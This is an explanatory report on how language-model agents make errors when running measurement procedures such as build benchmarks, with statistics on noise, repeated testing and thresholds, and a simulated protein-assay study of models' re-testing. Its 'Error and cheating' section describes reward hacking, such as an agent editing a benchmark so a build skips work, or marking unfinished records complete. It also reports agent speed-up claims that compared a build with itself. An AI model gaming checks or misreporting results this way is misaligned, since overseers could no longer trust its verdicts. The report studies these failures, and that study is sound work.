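# How language-model agents fail when they run measurement procedures, and which checks help

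## What a measurement procedure asks of an agent

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. On its own, it answers once and stops. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. Agents now do measurement work as well as write code. They run tests, read logs, compare readings that vary from run to run, and apply a rule that somebody wrote beforehand to reach a verdict, often with nobody watching.

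Engineers call the software around a model the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components, several of which bear directly on measurement. One sets the order of the steps and when work stops, another checks outputs and keeps records, and another handles retries and time limits. The paper cites a comparison on 169 programming tasks in which a single package of harness changes, with the model held fixed, raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

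In software testing, the older use of "harness" is the set of scripts that runs code under observation, and in machine learning it is often the program that grades a model. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, separates the agent harness from both because it acts during the task, and requires it to contain at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead leaves all reasoning to the model and describes a harness that does not second-guess the model's outputs. In a measurement procedure, the model may ignore a written instruction to "check that the machine is idle", but a few lines of code that read the processor load and block the test when it is too high will work whatever the model does. Gertler and his co-authors also distinguish written guidance from enforced rules, and say that a mandatory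 check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

### One procedure, step by step

Metrology, the science of measurement, had most of the necessary vocabulary long before agents existed. The JCGM, a joint committee of international standards bodies, defines a measurement procedure as a detailed description of a measurement, "including any calculation to obtain a measurement result". An arithmetic mistake is therefore a mistake in the procedure. A 2012 guide by the same committee, distributed by the legal-metrology organisation OIML, divides a conformity test into three operations: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next. An agent usually has more to do than this, because nobody has set up the measurement for it.

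Suppose an agent must decide whether software build B is faster than build A, the version now in use. It has a benchmark, a program that runs a build on a fixed workload and logs the elapsed time. The rule is "accept B if it is at least 3% faster", meaning that B's run time is at most 97% of A's. Build A takes about 100 seconds, so B has to finish in about 97. Repeated runs of A on the same machine vary by a couple of seconds either side of 100, which is noise, since A has not changed. If the agent accepts B, an automatic pipeline installs it.

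The agent first confirms that the two files really are A and B, that the same compiler options produced both, and that nothing else is using the machine. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested speed-up claims that coding agents had attached to proposed changes in open-source projects. In two of the proposals, what was labelled a comparison of A and B was a comparison of A with itself. In one, the "before" and "after" profiles both came from the same branch of the code. In the other, the code didn't contain the improvement given in the description, and the new build was byte for byte identical to the old one.

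Next the agent runs the test. The order of runs matters, because a machine that slows down as it warms up will make whichever build runs last look slower. Qi and colleagues interleaved the versions in the order old, new, new, old for part of their own re-measurement. The agent then parses the log into numbers. A benchmark log may hold several times for one run (elapsed time, processor time, a warm-up pass), in different units, and it may stop before the run ends. Only the elapsed time of a completed load measures what the agent is testing.

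The agent then compares the readings. Suppose the log shows 101 seconds for A and 97 for B. The gap is about 4%, but two runs of A could easily differ by as much. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) repeats performance engineers' standing advice that single-run comparisons are unreliable, and gives the common recommendation of at least 30 executions.

The agent then applies the decision rule, the stated condition that turns measurements into a verdict. Metrologists define the term more strictly than everyday usage does, and the OIML guide requires a decision rule to describe how measurement uncertainty is taken into account when accepting or rejecting. By that standard, "accept B if it is at least 3% faster" is incomplete. It doesn't specify the number of runs, whether to use the mean or the median, or what to do when the measured gain is 3.1% and the noise is more than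 0.1 percentage points. In an unattended procedure, the agent has to fill these gaps.

Half-finished rules like this are in use. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a loop that revises a financial research agent. When the aim is to save money, the loop keeps a revision if the cost falls by at least 5% and the share of questions passed stays within 10 points of the first run. It decides from one run over 18 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the rule therefore filters revisions but does not prove that they work. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of agents that run long series of experiments, has a fuller rule. It estimates the noise floor, which is the variation between runs of unchanged code, and accepts an improvement outright only if it is more than twice that figure. A smaller improvement has to appear again in a second run with a different random seed.

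Once it has a rule, the agent stops or continues measuring. The guide lists "perform another measurement" as a possible decision beside accepting and rejecting, so taking more readings is a proper outcome. A stopping rule, such as "ten runs of each build, then decide", determines whether to continue. Finally, the agent reports its verdict, ideally with the readings, the number of runs and anything that went wrong. In practice, both agents and people often report less than this. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, examined 1,130 performance changes by agents and 1,130 by people. Among the changes that came with any evidence of validation, only 50.9% of the agents' and 52.4% of the people's included a performance figure.

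### Three kinds of error

The agent can be wrong about build B in two ways: it may accept the build when it falls short of the 3%, or reject it when it meets the 3%. Most of the failures described below involve three kinds of error in how the agent reaches its verdict.

Agents misread noisy or incomplete data at the parsing and comparing steps. For example, the agent sees 101 and 97 and attributes the gap to the builds, when it may only reflect variation between runs. Or the disk fills up 80 seconds into B's run, the log ends there, and the agent takes the last time stamp as the finish and concludes that B is 20% faster. Set-up faults also tend to surface at these steps. If both files are build A, the readings may be accurate, but they compare build A with itself.

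At the stop-or-continue step, an agent can stop too early or too late. It stops too early if it ends the procedure before collecting the evidence the verdict needs, for example by accepting B after one good pair of runs when the rule requires ten runs of each build. It stops too late if it keeps measuring without purpose. If B has taken around 120 seconds in all ten runs, forty more will not bring it under 97 and will waste machine time. Extra readings can also do harm if the agent repeats the test until a run happens to pass and then stops. Neither measuring more nor measuring less is safer in general, so the decision should depend on whether the next reading could change the verdict and whether it is the most useful one to take. In the experiments of *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents often failed to choose the most useful reading.

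An agent can also misapply the decision rule even with enough sound readings. If the rule is to accept B only when it is at least 3% faster than A, the agent might measure a 2.6% improvement, round it to 3% and accept B. It might compare B's best run with A's average. It might also forget the threshold during a long session and accept B for being faster at all.

The verdict alone often doesn't show which of these occurred. A build with a true gain of 1% may pass because of a lucky pair of runs, an early stop or a rounded figure, and each has a different remedy. Telling them apart requires a record of the agent's steps, and existing classifications of agent failure are based on plans or such records. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, sort faulty plans into six categories, including premature conclusion, violation of a stated constraint, and logic errors such as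 a missing prerequisite. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, manually reviewed 900 records of three models at work and found four recurring patterns. Two have clear counterparts in the build example: acting on a guess without first inspecting the data, and substituting something plausible for something missing. Neither list has a category for noise. The omission is understandable in Roig's case, because the tasks involved files, tables and databases, where a second look returns the same result as the first. But good performance on such tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent will compare noisy measurements such as 101 and 97.

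### Preconditions, postconditions and reference data

Programmers and laboratories use three kinds of checks to guard against these errors. A precondition must be true before a step runs. In the example, the machine must be idle before the benchmark starts. A postcondition must be true of a step's result before anyone uses it. In the example, the log must have a start line, an end line and one time for each run before the agent takes a number from it. Reference data are readings or cases whose correct answer is already known. The simplest reference for the build test is a comparison of A with itself. The correct answer is "no difference", so if the procedure returns "accept", the procedure is faulty.

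A harness can enforce such checks without relying on the model. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that fixes the order of work (load the data, validate, calculate, report), allows one tool at each stage, and checks the form of each output before the next stage begins. A check on form catches a missing number but passes a wrong one that has the right form, such as the 80 seconds from the broken log. Errors that remain after a check is added are called residual failures.

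Comparing a thing with itself checks more, because it tests the whole procedure from set-up to verdict. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of one unchanged harness on 51 robot tasks. The totals were stable, at 30, 30 and 31 successes, but only because changes in individual tasks cancelled out: 20 of the 51 had different outcomes between runs. The researchers used this variation to work out how often their promotion rule would accept a worthless change. The rule keeps a new harness if it passes at least three more test episodes than the old one and has no more unsafe ones. A harness with no real advantage would pass about 28% of the time. The researchers had made the rule permissive on purpose and based their conclusions on separate data, a precaution that would have seemed unnecessary from the totals alone.

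### Error and cheating

An agent can also produce a wrong verdict by gaming the test. For example, it might edit the benchmark so that B skips half the load and therefore passes. Researchers call this reward hacking and have written about it extensively. This report covers errors, in which the agent tries to follow the procedure as written and gets it wrong.

Honest failure and hacking can look identical from outside. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a record-keeping task with a visible completion score and scripted three ways of reaching a perfect score with only half the work correct. In the first, the agent worked through every record and made mistakes. In the second, it marked unfinished records as complete, and in the third, it removed them from the count. All three had the same score and the same true progress, and only a replay that undid the suspect actions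 told them apart. Kezendirane points out that the labels describe behaviour and cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion, so some cases in both categories will remain doubtful. Kezendirane also reports that honest failures are far more common than hacking, which is a reason to study them separately.

### When nobody is watching

A person who runs the build test by hand can notice many signs of trouble, such as a loud fan, a log that looks short, or a second run that takes oddly long. When an agent runs the test unattended, people see only what the agent reports, and "B accepted, 4% faster" looks the same whether it is based on thirty clean runs or one truncated log. Some wrong verdicts come from silent failures, which return plausible output and no error message, so the agent may not have seen any sign of trouble either.

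Software projects already merge agents' performance fixes with little recorded review. Qi and colleagues studied 306 fixes that people had their agents write and then merged themselves. Of these, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from any person. The researchers also re-measured a different set of 30 merged fixes. They found that 18 achieved the claimed improvement, 3 achieved a smaller one, and 9 produced no significant gain or made the code slower. All 30 had been merged, so merging did not distinguish those 9 from the rest. The researchers chose the 30 partly because they were easy to run, so the proportions may not hold for agents' fixes in general.

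The damage grows when later steps build on the verdict. Once the pipeline has installed B, build C has to beat it, and if B's 97 seconds was a lucky run, C has to beat a time that B itself does not usually reach. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies this process in systems that revise an agent over many rounds and keep whatever scores better. This selection favours lucky results, so the recorded scores rise without any gain in ability. Repeated runs of the same method also diverge, and by the final round the standard deviation between them had reached roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the method and the model.

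Statistical theory shows how often a given rule must err at a given level of noise. Controlled experiments, where the researchers know the true answer, show which errors agents make and how often. Laboratory trials and records of deployed systems show whether the same errors occur in real work, where the true answer is harder to establish. Trials of added checks show which of these errors the checks eliminate.

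## What statistics says about noise, repeated looks and thresholds

Long before anyone automated the work, statisticians had explained how most of the errors in the build example arise. They did this largely for clinical trials and weapons testing, but their results hold whether a person or an agent applies the rule.

### How many runs the 3% rule needs

Suppose a shorter benchmark than the one above takes about 100 milliseconds (ms) per run. Short runs tend to vary more in proportion to their length, so suppose repeated runs of one build have a standard deviation of 5 ms. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds of readings fall within 5 ms of the average. Suppose also that builds A and B are equally fast, so "accept" is the wrong verdict. B passes the 3% rule if it appears at least 3 ms faster than A.

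With one run of each build, both readings vary, so the difference between them varies more than either does. Each reading has a standard deviation of 5 ms, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1 ms. The 3 ms threshold is only 0.42 standard deviations from zero, so if the noise is normally distributed, a build B that is no better than A will pass about 34% of the time.

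Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. The average of n runs has a squared standard deviation of 25/n, and the difference between two such averages has 50/n. Statisticians call the square root of this figure the standard error of the difference:

standard error = σ × √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run and n is the number of runs of each build. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials, uses the same expression to find the smallest difference a trial can detect. With 20 runs of each build, the standard error is 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6 ms. The threshold is now 1.9 standard errors from zero, and B passes about 3% of the time. Since n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

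| Runs of each build | Standard error | B passes if it is no faster | B passes if it is 5% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 ms | 34% | 61% |
| 5 | 3.2 ms | 17% | 74% |
| 10 | 2.2 ms | 9% | 81% |
| 20 | 1.6 ms | 3% | 90% |
| 30 | 1.3 ms | 1% | 94% |

More runs do little for a build close to the threshold. If B's true gain is exactly 3%, half of its measured gains fall below 3% however many runs the agent makes. A build with a true gain of 2.9% will also pass nearly half the time. Adding a margin makes such passes rarer but rejects more builds that do meet the threshold, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between these errors. With 20 runs of each build, for example, the agent could require a measured gain of 5.6 ms, which is the threshold plus 1.645 standard errors. A build with a true gain below 3% would then pass at most 5% of the time, but a build with a true gain of 5% would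 pass only about 35% of the time.

### Picking the best of several candidates

The errors grow when an agent compares several builds and keeps the fastest. Suppose it tests ten new builds, all exactly as fast as A. Each reading has a 0.933 chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations too fast, so the chance that this holds for all ten is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half. The winning reading is therefore at least 1.5 standard deviations too fast about half the time, and its average error is also about 1.5 standard deviations. On average, this makes the winner appear nearly 8 ms faster than it is with one run per build, and 1.7 ms faster with 20 runs per build.

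Picking the best of several builds weakens the protection that the 20 runs gave. One worthless build passes the 3% rule about 3% of the time, but if the agent measures ten of them against the same 20 readings of A, at least one passes about 16% of the time. The agent can correct for this by measuring the winner and A again and deciding on the new readings alone. The luck that made the build win doesn't carry over, so a worthless winner passes the second test only 3% of the time, and a worthless build passes both tests in about one contest in 200. The agent should also report the second measurement, because selection has inflated the first.

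Repeating a measurement guards against a lucky result only if the repeat changes whatever produced the luck. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) studies researchers who use a language model to label data and adjust the prompt until the labels show an effect. Running the same model again would tend to repeat the error, because the researcher chose the prompt to suit that model. The paper instead tests committing to the prompt and then running it on the next model released. It uses two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available. Across 20 models and 11 sets of prompts and settings, the false effect failed to reappear on the next model in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other, so the next model repeated the error about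 a quarter of the time.

### Testing after every batch

An agent may also test a single build repeatedly as the readings come in. The usual test computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Testing "at 5%" means declaring a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, so when there is no real difference, a single test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the agent tests after every batch of runs and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall rate rises above 5%.

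Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how equally spaced looks at accumulating data affect the overall false-positive rate. The last column gives the stricter significance level needed at each look to bring that rate back to 5%.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
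| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

These rates count false differences in either direction, so half of the false alarms would favour B. The rate keeps rising, to 37% at 100 looks and 53% at 1,000, and a false alarm is certain if the number of looks is unlimited. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call the practice by its traditional name, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

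People made this mistake long before agents did. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that in 33 of them, researchers had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 trials for which he received an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none. McPherson had already warned doctors in a two-page note that ten unadjusted looks raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also urged researchers to fix the number and timing of looks beforehand, which Pocock's correction requires. If an agent plans five looks and then takes a sixth, its false-positive rate is no longer 5%.

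Pocock applied the correction to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks. At the last look, tumours had responded in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, the corrected threshold for five looks, so Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

Even when the threshold is corrected for repeated looks, the reported effect can still be too large. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes a simulation with ten looks, a corrected threshold and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The trials that reached significance reported an average effect of 0.53. Trials stop when their readings happen to be high, so an agent that stops early on a real improvement will usually overstate it.

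### Wald's sequential test

Another approach is to design the test so that results can be checked continuously. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the idea to Garret Schuyler, a US Navy captain who objected that firing a fixed number of rounds was wasteful because an experienced officer could often see the answer after the first few hundred. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

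The test compares two hypotheses fixed in advance, such as "no gain" and "a 3% gain". The agent keeps a running product that starts at 1. After each reading, it divides the probability of that reading under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, and multiplies the product by this ratio. It accepts the second hypothesis if the product reaches an upper boundary and the first if the product falls to a lower one. Otherwise it takes another reading. For a false-positive rate α and a miss rate β, the usual approximate boundaries are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). Ramdas and Wang use the slightly stricter 1/α and β, or 20 and 0.05 when both error rates are 5%.

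They work through a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the total by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses to hold both error rates at 5%. In their simulations, Wald's test needed an average of 138 tosses for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. When the coin was more biased than expected, landing heads 65% of the time, the test stopped after an average of 76 tosses. Wald proved that when one of the two hypotheses is true, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer readings on average.

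For the builds, the agent can run A and B in pairs and record d, the number of milliseconds by which B was faster. With noise of 5 ms per run, each pair multiplies the total by e raised to the power (0.06 × d − 0.09). If A takes 101 ms and B takes 97 ms, d is 4 and the total is multiplied by only 1.16. This apparent 4% gain is very weak evidence, and the agent would need 20 pairs with the same gap to reach the upper boundary. When the true gain is either zero or 3%, the test takes about 33 pairs on average, compared with 60 for a fixed-sample test with 5% error rates. The test is slowest when the true gain is halfway between zero and 3%, where it takes about 58 pairs on average and is equally likely to reach either verdict.

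Looking after every reading does no harm because the running total behaves like a fair bet. A fair coin is equally likely to give 1.2 or 0.8, which average 1, so the total averages 1 no matter when the agent stops. A quantity that never goes below zero and averages 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. This is Ville's inequality, and it covers any stopping point, including one forced by a time limit or a crashed machine. An agent that accepts only when the total has reached 20 therefore keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5%.

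Later work extends this protection to more complicated comparisons. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) develops p-values for website experiments that users may check at any time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tests a similar method on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, but this method kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

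All of this depends on describing the noise correctly. If the agent assumes 5 ms of noise and the true figure is 10 ms, the paired test will accept a worthless build nearly 30% of the time. An agent therefore has to measure the noise floor before using Wald's test.

### Many comparisons at once

Testing many builds once each also raises the overall false-positive rate. *Experimentwise Error Rate*, a short online reference, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in c independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^c, where α is the false-positive rate of each test. For nine tests at 5%, that is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Ten tests would give 40%, about twice the rate for ten looks at one growing set of readings. Successive looks share most of their data, so they provide fewer independent chances for a false alarm.

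The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With nine builds, each p-value must be at or below 0.0056. Holm's method, from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979), gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The agent sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and declares no difference for that build or any after it.

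Suppose the three smallest of the nine p-values are 0.002, 0.006 and 0.03. The first passes against 0.05/9, which is 0.0056, and the second passes against 0.05/8, which is 0.00625. The third fails against 0.05/7, which is 0.0071, so the agent stops with two builds accepted. Bonferroni's correction would have accepted only one. Relaxing the threshold after each acceptance is safe because a build that is really different can't be a false alarm, and if the accepted build isn't really different, the false alarm has already happened. If m of the nine builds are not really different, the procedure tests the first of them against a threshold no higher than 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

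Holm's procedure is valid even when the tests aren't independent. In an example with ten tests, two of them on real effects of moderate size, Bonferroni's correction found both of those effects 43.9% of the time and Holm's procedure found both 56.5% of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better". But neither correction helps if the agent tries nine builds and records only the one that worked, because both corrections depend on the total number of tests run.

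### Long procedures and shared errors

The same multiplication applies to the steps of a procedure. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, its probability of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. To complete 95% of such procedures without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

The figure of 0.36 is the share of runs with no error at all. A run with errors can still reach the right verdict, because some errors don't affect it (one misread time among twenty, for example) and the agent may notice and repair others. The figure also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. If all the errors came from one cause, such as a wrong setting that spoils every step in 2% of runs, the other 98% of runs would be free of error. If we know only that each step is right 98% of the time, the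 share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 0 to 98%.

Repeated attempts by real agents are far from independent. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If its attempts had been independent, each with that chance of success, about 88% of the tasks would have been solved at least once in five attempts, and about 0.5% would have been solved all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, so further attempts on a hard task added less than the average suggests. Two attempts at the same task also often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up following different strategies.

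A check that resembles the thing it checks can repeat its errors. Suppose an agent misreads 10 logs in 100, and a second reading catches nine errors in ten. If the two readings fail independently, one error remains. But if eight of the ten errors arise because the agent mistakes processor time for elapsed time, and the second reading does the same, it can catch only the two random errors. About eight errors then remain, and the agreement between the two readings would still look reassuring. A different program that parses the log, or a reference run of known elapsed time, would help more than a third reading by the same agent.

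Averaging has the same weakness, because each new run is in effect a check on the earlier ones. Suppose the state of the machine shifts all readings in a session by the same amount, and this shift has a standard deviation of 2 ms between sessions. If the agent measures A in one session and B in another, the difference between the two shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.8 ms, which more runs in those sessions can't reduce. A worthless build would pass the 3% rule about 14% of the time even after thousands of runs, though the risk calculated from the standard error formula would be near zero. Alternating A and B within one session, as Qi and colleagues did, largely cancels the shift because it affects both builds equally.

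Comparing A with itself can miss an error that also affects the real test. If the agent reads the wrong column of the log, it will do so for both copies and still correctly find no difference. To expose the mistake, the agent needs to compare A with something known to differ, such as a copy of A with a deliberate 10% delay.

We can use statistical theory to work out how much harm each of these mistakes does, but not which ones agents make or how often they do things like re-test a noisy reading or report an effect where there is none.

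## Experiments on noisy readings with known true values

Most experiments in which researchers know the true value behind each reading are simulations. The most detailed is Wellocate, from *Explore or Confirm?* by Abdul Karim and Matt Keon (October 2026). It models a common problem in protein and drug discovery. A laboratory can test only a few candidates at a time, so it has to choose between trying new ones and re-testing those that looked good.

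### The simulated assay

An assay is a laboratory test that measures a property of a sample, such as how strongly a protein binds to its target. In Wellocate, a candidate is a string of four letters, each standing for one of 20 amino acids, so there are 160,000 candidates. Each candidate has a true value that the agent never sees. A campaign has 15 rounds of four measurements, 60 in all. The agent then nominates one candidate, and the agent's score is that candidate's true value.

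Each reading is the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. Karim and Keon took this figure from the counting error in a real experiment on the protein GB1. A candidate with a true value of 7.7 therefore reads between about 7.1 and 8.3 two thirds of the time. About 15% of orders fail at random and return nothing, but still use up a measurement. Most random proteins don't work at all, so the simulation rejects any candidate outside the top 7% and requires a replacement. After three rejected replacements in a row, the agent loses that measurement.

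The simulation uses three "landscapes", which are tables of every candidate's true value. Karim and Keon generated one, the grid, by computer. The other two come from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled because a model might have memorized the published results. When Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was given the real GB1 letters, it named the best known variant in the first round in 11 of 20 campaigns. The best candidate on every landscape has a true value of 8.76.

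Three figures describe a finished campaign. The re-testing share is the fraction of measurements that went to candidates the agent had already measured. The exploration loss is the gap in true value between the best candidate in the landscape and the best one the agent measured. The selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it nominated. If the best candidate in the landscape is worth 8.76, the best one measured is worth 8.0, and the agent nominates one worth 7.7, the exploration loss is 0.76 and the selection loss is 0.3. Re-testing reduces the selection loss because it exposes lucky readings, such as the fastest time among ten equally fast builds, but it uses measurements that the agent could have used to look for a better candidate.

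Karim and Keon compared the models with three simple scripts that had the same budget and noise. The guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times each round. The informed rule does the same but also uses information about which candidates work. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds at each position and tests the new candidates with the highest predicted values. It also re-tests one leading candidate per round and its top four in the last three rounds.

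### Over-confirming and under-confirming

Each round, the model received the task and all its previous orders and readings, and replied with its next four orders. It had no tools, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error. The table gives the re-testing share and the average true value of the final pick.

| | Grid: re-tests | Grid: pick | GB1: re-tests | GB1: pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: pick |
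|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |
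| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |

On the grid, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests, far more than any of the scripts. Karim and Keon call this over-confirming. Gemini 3.1 Pro under-confirmed. It re-tested 14% of the time, and in 78% of its campaigns it nominated a candidate that it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

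All five models finished the grid with modestly worse candidates than the guessing rule. Every campaign starts from a candidate with a value of 6.87. The models ended 0.11 to 0.25 below the guessing rule, which is about 6% to 13% of the difference in value between the starting candidate and the best one.

The over-confirmers chose very well among the candidates they had measured, with selection losses of 0.02 to 0.12, compared with 0.23 for the guessing rule. But they had measured few good candidates, and their exploration losses were 0.94 to 1.04, compared with 0.67 for the guessing rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but had a selection loss of 0.38. GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested only slightly more than the scripts but explored almost as poorly as the over-confirmers, with an exploration loss of 0.93.

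The share of measurements spent on re-tests therefore doesn't by itself determine how well a search goes. Karim and Keon also trained a small program by trial and error on other generated landscapes. It spent only about 10% of its measurements on re-tests, mostly to repeat orders that had failed, yet it picked better candidates on the grid than all five language models.

### When re-testing doesn't pay

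On the two proteins, the guessing and informed rules did best with no deliberate re-tests. The top ten candidates on the grid lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the best, so a single reading can't rank them. They span 2.95 standard deviations on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ, so one reading is usually enough there. When Karim and Keon increased the noise, re-testing began to help at about four times the original level on PhoQ and eight times on GB1.

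By this standard, every model re-tested too much on the proteins, even Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GB1, its selection loss was 0.10, while its exploration loss was 3.76. Telling it to re-test more often would have addressed its main weakness on the grid but wasted measurements on GB1.

Over-confirming hurt results much more on GB1 than on the grid. Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 measured 2.4. Their final picks had values of about 1, compared with 6 for the guessing rule's pick.

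GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, averaged higher than the guessing rule on both proteins. It led by 0.28 on GB1 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.53), but 12 of its 30 campaigns ended with the same candidate, so they were not independent successes. When Karim and Keon allowed for this, the interval included zero. They found the same problem on PhoQ, where Sol nominated one candidate in 14 of 30 campaigns. Sol was at least roughly level with the guessing rule on the proteins and may have been better.

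### Four attempted remedies

Karim and Keon tested three possible reasons for over-confirming, each with its own aid. If the models lose track of their readings, a running summary of each candidate's count, average and standard error should help. If they don't know where to look, a note on how the landscape works should help. If they run out of candidates worth trying, a list of ten untried candidates, called the Menu, should help. Each candidate on the Menu is one letter away from one of the agent's three best, and a simple statistical model ranks them. The table shows how each aid changed the re-testing share on the grid, in percentage points.

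| | Running summary | Landscape note | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

Only the Menu made a large difference. On the grid, it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 find better candidates, but they chose less well among them, so their final picks were about as good as without it. On GB1, where these models barely searched without the Menu, it raised their final picks by more than three units and closed most of the gap to the guessing rule.

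Karim and Keon conclude that over-confirmers re-test because they run short of new candidates worth testing. The Menu results support this, but a shortage is probably not the whole cause. With the Menu, all three models still spent more than half of their measurements on the grid on re-tests. In a separate one-round test, every new candidate was valid. The prompt also stated that readings were exact, so a repeat could reveal nothing. Repeats still made up 24% of Opus 4.7's orders, 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 56% of DeepSeek V3.1's. The shares rose to between 62% and 95% with noisy readings, so the models do respond to noise.

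With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-tested 7 to 12 points less, but their final picks got worse, mainly because they found poorer candidates. Giving DeepSeek V3.1 an explicit rule for choosing its final candidate appeared to improve its picks by 0.07, but in a repeat on 120 new campaigns the gain was 0.008, with an interval that included zero.

To test the fourth remedy, which was for under-confirming, Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's grid campaigns and replaced its last four orders with re-tests of its leading candidates. Spreading these over the top three or top four candidates recovered about 23% of the selection loss. Using the last two rounds to re-test the top three recovered about 27%. By that stage the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, and a few re-tests could cover only a handful of them. The researchers infer that an agent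 should re-test throughout a campaign, though the replay didn't try this.

### Limits of the simulation

The comparison favours the scripts because Karim and Keon set the number of re-tests for the guessing and informed rules after the runs, choosing whatever worked best on each landscape. The models had no such tuning. With no re-tests, the guessing rule's average pick on the grid falls from 7.87 to 7.71, about level with the models. The finding that every model did worse than a simple script therefore depends partly on knowing the right number of re-tests.

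The simulated noise is also simpler than real laboratory noise. In a laboratory, instruments drift and batches differ, and repeating a measurement can reveal these faults. Making a new protein also usually costs more than measuring an old one again, whereas in Wellocate both use the same amount of the budget. Both differences could make re-testing more worthwhile in practice. The agents were minimal, and one with tools or a planning system might divide its budget differently. Only one model under-confirmed, and it did so on only one landscape.

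### The same measurement inside a larger task

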